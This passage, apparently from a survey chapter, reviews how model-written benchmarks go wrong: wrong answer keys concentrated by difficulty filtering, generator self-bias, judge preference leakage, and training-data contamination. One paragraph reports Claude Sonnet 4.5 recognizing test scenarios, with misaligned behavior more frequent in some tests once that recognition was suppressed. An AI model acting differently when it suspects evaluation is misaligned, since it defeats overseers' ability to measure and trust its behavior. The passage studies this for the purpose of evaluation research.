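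In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed the remaining steps with several generators at once, so the generators can be compared. They summarized existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs as lists of topics, terms and constraints. Each generator received a summary and quotas for topic, format and difficulty, then wrote about 300 items and the answer key.

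Automatic checks then looked for missing fields and broken formats, and a judge flagged items that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. The checks in *BenchBench* removed about 11% of 16,669 items. Filters can also look for badly written questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives a judge 19 rules that educators use for multiple-choice questions. One rule requires the question and the options to agree grammatically, because a mismatch can give the answer away.

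A panel of ten or twelve models then attempted the items. An item's difficulty is the share of the panel that gets it right, and its discrimination is the correlation between the models' marks on the item and their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the rest. If the best three get an item right and the other two get it wrong, its discrimination is 0.87. If the key is wrong and matches the mistake that the two weakest models make, the discrimination is −0.87. A negative value is therefore a reason to check the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses similar statistics to choose items for experts to inspect, and up to 84% of the items it flagged had evident flaws.

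Zheng and colleagues report that generators with more rejected items also wrote items that discriminated less well (correlation −0.62). They conclude that many sets of items look hard only because they are faulty. That may be true, but the correlation is based on only six generators and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected items (3.5%) and the highest average discrimination (0.30). Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation is only about −0.15. A model's own accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well it wrote tests (rank correlation 0.37).

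The last step is for people to check a sample, which is harder than it sounds. Two raters examined 146 of the *BenchBench* items. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%), but they agreed on only one of the five. Their ratings of whether items were ambiguous agreed less than chance would predict. The automatic checks rejected a much larger share of items than the raters did, so either the checks rejected many sound items or the raters missed faults. An audit of this size can't show which explanation is right.

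### Keeping only the items that a strong model fails

Developers usually want a hard benchmark, so they often discard the items that a strong model gets right. Like any filter for hard problems, this can raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the strong model is marked wrong on all 50. If it answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, the filter keeps 95 of them along with the 50, and 34% of the finished benchmark has wrong keys. If it answers 98% correctly, the filter keeps only 19 of them, and the share with wrong keys rises to 72%.

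In general, if a fraction e of the drafts have wrong keys and the model answers a fraction a of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The share rises as a approaches 1, so a better filtering model makes a worse benchmark unless the drafts also improve. This is hard to detect from the scores. A solver that answered every question correctly would score 66% on the first benchmark and 28% on the second, and both scores look like ordinary results on a hard test that solvers have not yet mastered.

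An initial error rate of 5% is realistic. *Fantastic Bugs* cites an estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of human-written arithmetic problems, are invalid. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) read 120 questions that a model had written from textbooks and found faults in nine, or 7.5%. Starting from 7.5%, the filter with the 90% model would produce a benchmark in which 45% of the keys are wrong.

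The assumption that the model fails every item with a wrong key is pessimistic if the same model wrote the keys. It will sometimes repeat its own mistake and match the wrong key, which removes the item. If this removed 20 of the 50 items with wrong keys, the share of wrong keys would be 24% with the 90% model and 61% with the 98% model.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, went through a filter of this type. People wrote the questions, the developers accepted only those that several leading models had failed, and experts then reviewed them. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used a literature-search agent and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. The benchmark's developers later reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in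 a similar subset.

Even careful authors could end up with error rates this high after filtering. If the filter kept every faulty question but only one sound question in five, an initial error rate of 7.5% would rise to 29%. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has published the error rate before filtering. Disputed answers are also more likely in subjects where the research conflicts.

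The easiest remedy is to have people check the items after the filter instead of before. In the first example, they would read 145 items rather than 1,000 and find all 50 wrong keys. A team can also require that at least one model from an unrelated developer give the same answer as the key. This confirms many keys without human effort, but it discards sound items that no model can yet solve, which the team may want most.

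### Measuring self-bias

A generator that repeats its own mistakes has an advantage when it sits its own test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this self-bias. They could not simply compare a model's score on its own benchmark with its score on a human-written one, since one benchmark may be harder. They divided the model's score on each benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models, and then took the difference:

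self-bias = (model's score / reference average) on its own benchmark − (model's score / reference average) on the human-written benchmark.

For example, a model might score 80% on a benchmark it wrote, where the reference models average 64%, and 69% on a human-written one, where they average 60%. The ratios are 1.25 and 1.15, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote benchmarks and were tested on every model's benchmarks. The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics, measured against the human-written MATH benchmark, and 0.058 for language understanding, measured against MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For a model whose true performance equals the reference average, a bias of 0.103 raises the score by about 10%, or 6 points on a test where the other models average 60%.

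Dividing by the reference average matters because some families write harder items than others. *BenchBench* used a simpler measure, a model family's accuracy on its own items minus its accuracy on other families' items. On its English computer science questions, most families scored slightly higher on their own items, such as 2.6 points for GPT models, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own and Qwen 3.1 points lower. Claude and Qwen had also written the hardest items for the panel as a whole, so their negative results may reflect that difficulty and hide an advantage like the other families'.

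A weakness of the measure in *SILENCER* is that it treats the human-written benchmark as correct. Some models did relatively worse on nearly every generated benchmark than on MATH or MMLU-Pro, and Yuan and colleagues found signs that those models had seen the human-written questions in training. This contamination inflates their ratio on the human-written benchmark, which hides part of their self-bias and makes uncontaminated models appear more self-biased than they are.

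### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible sources by changing one part of a benchmark at a time. They measured the effect of style by having a model paraphrase the human-written questions and then answer them, with its answers graded against the original keys. For subject matter, they used questions the model had written, but OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators, rewording the questions and supplying the keys. For wrong keys, they kept the human-written questions and had the model supply the keys.

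| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects add up to more than the self-bias, so they must overlap. Wrong answer keys account for most of the self-bias on both tasks. This helps benchmark developers, because checking an answer key is easier than judging whether the choice of questions suits one model.

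*SILENCER* proves that, averaged over a group of models, marking each model with its own answer key never gives a lower expected score than marking it with keys drawn from the whole group. Suppose one model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and another answers A 40% of the time and B 60%. If each model writes a key and then answers the question again, the first matches its own key 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and the second 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, an average of 60%. If each answers against the other's key, they match 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. These figures don't depend on whether A or B is right, so a model can benefit from its own key even when the key is wrong.

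### What the remedy achieved

*SILENCER*'s remedy is to combine several generators. Each generator merges the topics proposed by all of them, paraphrases the others' questions, and reconsiders its answer keys after reading the others' answers and reasoning. The method then mixes the resulting benchmarks into one, giving more weight to those whose scores agree with the mixture. It starts with equal weights, correlates the models' scores on each benchmark with their scores on the mixture, uses the correlations as new weights, and repeats this until the weights settle.

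The table gives the self-bias at each stage, followed by the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated benchmark and on a human-written one. For the third task, commonsense reasoning, the human-written benchmark is HellaSwag. The starting values differ a little from those above because the groups of reference models differ.

| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
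|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 / 0.79 | 0.080 / 0.68 | 0.110 / 0.65 |
| With corrected topics, wording and keys | 0.100 / 0.84 | 0.052 / 0.71 | 0.093 / 0.66 |
| With equal mixing as well | 0.022 / 0.92 | 0.008 / 0.80 | 0.018 / 0.78 |
| With weighted mixing instead | 0.014 / 0.94 | 0.001 / 0.83 | 0.005 / 0.81 |

Averaged across these tasks and a second way of generating items, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full method used about 30% more tokens.

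Mixing items from several generators accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of its effect is dilution. With three generators, each model wrote a third of the items. If its advantage on that third stayed the same, the overall self-bias in mathematics would fall from 0.100 to about 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. With seven generators, dilution alone would give 0.014, and they measured 0.008. Each generator may therefore keep most of its advantage on the items it wrote. This matters little when comparing models that each wrote an equal share, but a new model that wrote none of the items would still be at a slight disadvantage.

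A self-bias near zero also doesn't mean the keys are right. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys in mathematics rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell slightly. If all seven generators make the same mistake, none of them gains an advantage, and neither comparing answers nor mixing benchmarks will reveal the error. Filtering for difficulty would then concentrate the remaining wrong keys, as it would in a benchmark with a single author.

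### Preference leakage

Training a model on data generated by its future judge, or by a model closely related to that judge, can give it an advantage even if it neither wrote nor graded the test. *Preference Leakage* (2025), by Li, Sun and others, named this effect and described three relationships that can cause it. The model that generated the training data and the judge may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. In the paper's experiments, judges tended to prefer models trained on data from a model related to them in one of these ways.

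Suppose developers train one small model on answers from GPT-4o and an otherwise identical one on answers from Gemini. The first will pick up some of GPT-4o's style, such as the way it organizes an answer. If GPT-4o then judges the two models and favors its own style, the first model will win some comparisons without giving better answers. Using Gemini as the judge should reverse the advantage, so a test with both judges can reveal the bias. Readers can't detect it from a public leaderboard with a single judge, particularly when developers don't disclose which model's output they trained on.

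Using judges related to the models that wrote a benchmark can also distort judgments of its quality. *CHIMERA* (2026) asked o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank sets of three mathematics or physics problems, one from Humanity's Last Exam, one written by GPT-5 and one written by Gemini 3 Pro. Both judges gave the model-written problems higher average scores for clarity, sound formulation and depth of reasoning. However, each judge came from the same developer as one of the two writers, and the ranking did not measure how many answer keys were correct. Repeating the comparison with judges from other developers would show whether the preference persists, but human experts would still have to verify the keys.

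### Agreement with human-written benchmarks

Most people use a benchmark to rank models, so a generated one could be useful despite many faults if it put them in the right order. The usual measure of this is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With four models there are six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

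The most favorable evidence comes from Majurski and Matuszek. Their method divides a document into sections, has a model list the topics in each section, and has it write one question per topic with an answer and an explanation. They applied it to passages from twelve existing question collections and compared 13 models on the generated questions and on the human-written ones for the same passages. When they pooled multiple-choice questions from five generators, the model rankings on the generated and human-written questions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.91. For open-ended questions it was 0.61.

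The correlation depended heavily on the generator. For multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.25 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick had also reworded the human-written questions to make them clear without the passage and written the wrong options, which could have made the two tests more alike. But rewording with other models changed the results very little, so this probably isn't the main reason for the high correlation.

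A benchmark can also rank models roughly correctly when its scores are nearly useless. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The correlation between accuracies on its questions and on the human-written ones was only 0.28, but the rank correlation was 0.75. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were easy because they were long. Generators add detail to remove ambiguity, and the detail seems to help the solver recall the answer.

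In a harder test, the researchers used open textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, and the rank correlation was 0.83. This is impressive because the generator saw none of the original questions and the two tests did not cover matching topics. The 120 questions they checked by hand came from this experiment. One of the nine they marked wrong asked about the protective film on stainless steel. The generated answer was chromium oxide, but the textbook passage mentioned only "an oxide layer". Chromium oxide is correct, so the number of errors depends partly on whether an answer must be true or must match the document.

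van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, obtained less encouraging results. They studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the relevant text to a language model, which writes an answer. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four collections, and the researchers compared these with about 100 human questions per collection. Two of the collections were internal company documents with questions from real users.

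When the four systems differed only in their search settings, they ranked similarly on the generated and human questions, with an average tau of 0.84 when measured by the BLEU score between answer and key. When the search stayed fixed and the comparison was between five language models, the rankings differed substantially, and some values of tau were low or even negative. GPT-4o was one of the five, so self-bias may have contributed. Real users also often asked general or vague questions, while the generated questions tended to be specific and technical, and the systems consistently did better on the generated ones.

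These results conflict less than they seem to. Passing more of the retrieved text to the language model usually improved the answers, so the search settings were easy to rank. Majurski and Matuszek's 13 models were also easy to rank, because they ranged from very small to very capable. But if two models would get 80% and 81% of all possible questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the better one will score lower on a random set of 100 questions about 39% of the time, even if the answer key has no errors. No benchmark of that size can reliably rank models that are so close, whoever writes it. Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models, which are often the ones developers most want to compare.

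*League of LLMs* (2025) has models evaluate one another instead of using a fixed benchmark. Its rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 with established mathematics benchmarks and 0.81 and 0.93 with two programming benchmarks. *BenchBench* also found that agreement varied sharply between subjects. Good agreement in one subject is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another, and a team entering a new field needs at least a small set of human-written questions for comparison. The team should also report how uncertain its scores are, which only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did.

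### Generated tests of behavior

Some benchmarks test how a model tends to behave instead of what it can do. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) used language models to write 154 collections of such tests. Many items presented a statement and asked the model whether it would say the same, with one answer labeled as showing the trait in question. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. This was strong evidence at the time that a model could write usable test items. The agreement shows that people could tell which answer expressed the trait, but not that a model choosing that answer would act accordingly.

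Later readers were more critical of the items. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* reports model-written items with made-up facts, answer options that hinted at the intended choice, and missing questions or options. It also found errors in the collection's human-written items. More seriously, models sometimes responded very differently to human-written and model-written items in the same category. If both sets measured only the same trait, their results should have been similar, so at least one set must also have measured something else, such as the model's reaction to a particular way of asking.

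Newer tools generate whole conversations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model follows a short instruction to probe another. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Bloom, released that December, starts from a description of a single behavior, such as sabotage or flattery, and creates scenarios to provoke that behavior. Anthropic's staff labeled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand to test the judge models. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

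These correlations concern the final step, in which a judge reads a transcript and rates how strongly it shows the behavior. The judge can do this well even if the scenario was badly designed, so the scenarios need a separate check.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) presents such a check for tests of customer service agents. Each test consists of a customer's request, a database and an answer key that describes how the agent should behave under the company's policy. A judge scores how well the answer key fits the request and the policy, and counts how many policy rules the request would break.

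To validate the scores, a human annotator rated 50 tests. Kendall's tau between the annotator and three judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. Ignoring ties, this means that a judge and the annotator put between 66% and 84% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was highest on the number of broken rules. Only one person rated the tests, so it is unknown how closely two people would have agreed.

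Koren and colleagues examined the low-scoring airline tests and found recurring faults in the descriptions of expected behavior. Some included made-up steps or told the agent to do something the policy forbids. Others handled compensation incorrectly, or omitted information the agent had to collect or the customer's confirmation before a change. Such a test penalizes an agent for following the policy, just as an overstrict test penalizes a correct program.

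The judges' scores also depend on how a benchmark is written. Koren and colleagues had the judges score the airline tests from τ³-bench, a human-made benchmark, and the fit between request and expected behavior averaged 3.5 or 4.5 out of 10, depending on the judge. These tests usually state just the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, while the generated tests spell out each step. The low scores may therefore be due more to the level of detail than to errors.

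Counting broken rules as a sign of quality could make tests less realistic. The τ³-bench requests broke an average of 0.4 to 0.6 rules each. A generator rewarded for this count could put several forbidden requests into one conversation, much as the theorem generator piled up "or" clauses. An agent might handle these obvious violations well but miss a single subtle one from an ordinary customer. Koren and colleagues did not train a generator on their scores, so they have not shown that this happens.

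Unrealistic scenarios can also change the result if a model recognizes them as tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, misaligned behavior became more frequent in some of the tests. In those cases, the original score had partly measured how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Less artificial scenarios reduce the problem, but a judge's opinion that a scenario looks realistic is weak evidence that the tested model will treat it as real. A more direct check is to compare the model's behavior on generated scenarios with its behavior on recorded user requests, matched for subject and difficulty.

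## Finding contamination in model-written data

A benchmark with clear questions and correct answer keys can still give misleading scores if the model being tested was trained on those questions. Model-written problems can cause this contamination in two ways.

In the first case, the generator has memorized part of a benchmark. When developers ask it for training problems, some that it writes are variants of test items. The solver trains on them, and its score on that benchmark rises more than its ability does. This can happen even if the developers kept the benchmark out of their own data.

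In the second case, the generator writes the test. Developers ask for new questions, but many of the ones it produces are close variants of questions from textbooks, forums and older benchmarks. Solvers trained on the same pages have already seen the originals.

### Why matching words misses rephrased problems

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of text that also appear in the test. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

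*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a rephrased problem gets past such a filter. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the rephrased version, "She eats three for breakfast every morning" becomes "She consumes three of them for her morning meal", and the other sentences change in the same way. The story, the numbers and the answer stay the same, but the two versions share no run longer than four words, so a filter that looks for ten-word runs doesn't detect the match.

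A filter that matches four-word runs would catch this problem, but it would also flag every other text that contains "at the farmers' market". Long runs can cause false alarms too. Many multiple-choice questions in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU have the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in that order, so two unrelated questions about group theory can look like copies.

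To measure how much rephrased test items can inflate scores, Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase whole test sets, rephrasing again any item that a word-matching filter still caught. They then trained 13-billion-parameter Llama models on the rephrased sets. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. They report a HumanEval score of 67.0% for GPT-4. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU still raised the English score to 80.9%. These are worst cases, because the models trained on a version of every test item and, for MMLU, made 16 passes through the set.

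### A detector for rephrased items

Yang and colleagues' detector first uses an embedding model to retrieve the training items most similar to each test item. GPT-4 then checks whether each retrieved item is a rephrased version of the test item.

They tested it on pairs from three MMLU subjects, half of them rephrased items and half random. An F1 score combines the share of duplicates a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on English and Chinese versions, and the ten-word filter scored 0 on both. Embeddings alone, with a fixed similarity threshold, scored from 0.11 to 0.99 on the English versions, depending on the subject and embedding model.

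The test was easier than real use. Its negative examples were random pairs, but in a real search GPT-4 compares the test item only with the training items that most resemble it. Duplicates are also much rarer in real use. If a detector catches 97% of duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs, about 99% of its warnings are correct when half the pairs are duplicates, but only about half are correct when one pair in a hundred is a duplicate.

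Yang and colleagues then searched several public training sets. The detector found versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. It found versions of 13 (7.9%) in Evol-Instruct-Code, which is also model-written.

These overlaps fit the first route, but they don't prove that the generators were reproducing HumanEval problems from their training data. One of the CodeAlpaca matches asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise that any collection for beginners might include. The detector also found matches for 31 HumanEval problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of code from public repositories. The solver's score benefits whether the generator copied a problem from its training data or produced it independently. Choosing a generator that wasn't trained on the benchmark would prevent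 only the copying.

### Duplicates in meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a much larger search of the same kind. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, covering all its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, Gemini models judged up to 100 of the most similar texts in each of five datasets. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate in meaning, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces competition problems.

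Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The Olmo 3 developers' procedure catches 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. All the methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried together catch 10.9% and 0.6%. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a search tool that also accepts approximate matches, lists 36 further cases in other material that exact matching had missed, each checked by hand.

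The number of duplicates a search finds depends on how many close matches it checks for each problem. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in CodeAlpaca, so they may have missed many duplicates.

A deeper search also produces more false alarms. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared their first judge with their own labels, it wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, 100 comparisons would almost always produce at least one false duplicate, even for an original problem. A stronger judge rechecked the flagged pairs, so the headline figures depend on how many mistakes it removed. Many of the duplicates must be real, because the judges accepted 60% to 85% of the most similar pairs (those with a cosine above 0.8). But the researchers call their figures lower bounds, which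 accounts for the duplicates they missed and not for false alarms.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. A training text counts if it states the same task or a more general one, or if it supplies the insight that the test problem requires. A textbook explanation of the right algorithm could therefore count. The results are grouped by training stage rather than by who wrote the text, so they don't show how many duplicates came from language models.

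Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles that the developers used to report the model's performance. They have since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rephrased versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, training on rephrased problems raised accuracy by 2 points on the half they came from and 7 on the other half. The model had never practiced the other half of either benchmark, so its gains there must have come from learning something about the benchmark's style of problem rather than recalling specific answers.

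They call this shallow generalization because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. The evidence that the generalization is shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gains. MuSR's related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%, and ZebraLogic's tests science knowledge.

In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the estimated natural rate. Scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. However, the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment doesn't show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score was inflated.

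### Detecting contamination from scores with ConStat

These searches require the training data, which most developers keep private. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use only scores. They call a model contaminated on a benchmark if it does better there than its score on a comparable reference benchmark would predict. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark and a group of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from established developers and added one that guesses at random.
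2. Score the reference models on both benchmarks, sort each list of scores and pair them by rank, so that the third-highest score on one goes with the third-highest on the other. A smooth curve through these pairs converts any score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspected model's score. In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated effect of contamination is 35 points.
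4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions to see whether chance could explain the difference. In the example, the p-value is 0.01%.

In symbols, the estimated effect for a model M is

δ = S(M) − F⁻¹(F_ref(S_ref(M))),

where S and S_ref are its scores on the two benchmarks. F_ref gives the share of reference models that score no higher on the reference benchmark, and F⁻¹ finds the score with the same rank on the original. The curve corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks, as dividing by the reference average did in *SILENCER*.

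The choice of reference benchmark determines what the test can detect. Rephrased versions of the original questions detect memorized wording. New questions in the same style also detect memorized problems. A different benchmark for the same skill can detect when a model has learned only the original benchmark's style, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with MuSR.

To validate the test, Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated 61 models by training them on test items or rephrased versions. The comparison with new questions identified 98% of them, and its estimates of contamination's effect closely matched the true effect (r² = 0.94). The comparison with rephrased questions identified 89% of the models trained on the original wording. The public model Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its performance on the new questions predicted.

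Comparisons between different benchmarks are the hardest to interpret. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on another mathematics benchmark predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gap, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while the other benchmark requires an immediate choice between options.

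### When a model writes the reference benchmark

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rephrased and new questions for these tests. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that a model probably finds its own questions easier, which would make the comparison with new questions unreliable for GPT-4 Turbo. The error would tend to hide contamination. If familiarity raises GPT-4 Turbo's score on the reference benchmark from 60% to 66%, the curve predicts a higher score on the original benchmark, and its actual score exceeds the prediction by less.

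They are less concerned about wrong answer keys, which they say affect all models equally. The later work on self-bias suggests otherwise, because wrong keys accounted for most of the advantage that models had on benchmarks they had written.

Reddy and Karmakar's *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) contains a possible example of the writer's advantage, although they don't interpret it that way. GPT-4o paraphrased 100 MMLU questions, and six models answered both versions. Average accuracy fell by 5 points on the paraphrased questions, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and some of the scores are implausible. DeepSeek-R1, the only other model to improve, scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing.

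In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues used ConStat to find out why some models did relatively worse on generated benchmarks than on human-written ones. With the generated benchmarks as the reference, ConStat indicated contamination on MATH for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, and on MMLU-Pro for those two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All four models had also written some of the generated benchmarks, so Dekoninck and colleagues' warning applies. But a model's advantage on problems it wrote would normally hide contamination, so it probably doesn't explain why these four were flagged, though it may explain why some of the other writers weren't. Format or style remains a possible cause, as with Phi-2. The two models flagged on MATH were both trained for long chains of reasoning, which may help more with competition problems written by people than with generated ones.

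### How much of MATH the Qwen models remember

Much of the evidence for self-play comes from Qwen models and older mathematics benchmarks. *Absolute Zero* started from Qwen2.5 models, and *R-Zero* reported its main gains on Qwen3 base models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether such models already knew the benchmark problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

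| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME exams make the most convincing comparison, because they have the same format and differ mainly in date. Skill at mathematics can't explain why a model can finish the sentences of one exam but not the other. Each exam has only 30 problems, but all five Qwen models show the same pattern.

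Wu and colleagues also measured how often models answered correctly when given only part of a problem. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly. They contrast this with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but that model got only 1.6% right when given the complete problems, so it makes a poor comparison. The instruction-tuned version of Llama correctly answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Some answers can evidently be guessed from part of a problem, but far fewer than half.

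### Whether contamination explains gains from training

A model that has memorized MATH-500 has an inflated score both before and after training. The measured gain would still be correct if the inflation stayed constant, but Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it changes during training.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, where each answer received a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, noticeably raised its accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect majority vote had a similar effect. Neither reward helped Llama much, and both eventually made it worse.

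Part of the increase came from the prompt format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with Qwen's standard chat template and 72.2% without it. A training run that starts from the lower figure can therefore gain more than 20 points just by getting the model used to the template.

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to memorization. GRPO limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6, so the effects of random rewards tend to cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. The result is a small but persistent push upwards. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already nearly sure of, which on a memorized problem is usually the right answer.

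If this is correct, random rewards shouldn't improve results on new problems. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and trained the model separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made the model much worse.

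They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. The experiment supports this but doesn't settle it, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They involve long decimals instead of competition mathematics, and the reward gives partial credit for close answers:

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

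where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny constant. One of the published problems has the answer 8586.000365. A model that ignores the complicated middle term, which contains most of the steps, answers 8586 and earns 0.9998. Repeating the random-reward runs and testing the models on a recent competition would have been a cleaner comparison.

Shao and colleagues, who had reported gains from random rewards earlier in 2025, argued instead that the gains come from training that brings out useful habits Qwen already has, such as working through a problem in code. Both effects could occur together. The *SILENCER* results are consistent with the memory explanation, because both models that ConStat flagged on MATH were built on Qwen2.5. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments add a third possibility, that a model gains from having seen similar problems without remembering the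 test items. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* acknowledges that later research hasn't settled the question.

The results from Wu and colleagues are a reason to distrust the size of gains measured on MATH-500, but they did not test self-play, so their results don't show how much of R-Zero's gain, for example, was real. Results on Llama, including SOAR's improvement on hard MATH problems, are probably less affected by this problem because Llama3.1-8B had memorized so little of MATH-500. Gains on AIME 2025 are also less suspect, although the exam has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

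Self-play on a Qwen model can also cause contamination by the first route. The generator starts with the same memory as the solver, so it could write variants of MATH problems even though nobody gave it any data. Checking for this would take little work. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per round, but a judge would only need to compare each of the 500 test problems with its five nearest questions, which is 2,500 comparisons.

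### A checking procedure

A team that trains or tests on model-written problems can apply these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Search all the training data, including everything the generator wrote, for runs of words from the test. This finds exact copies like those of ZebraLogic. It misses rephrased and translated items, and it raises false alarms over standard answer options.

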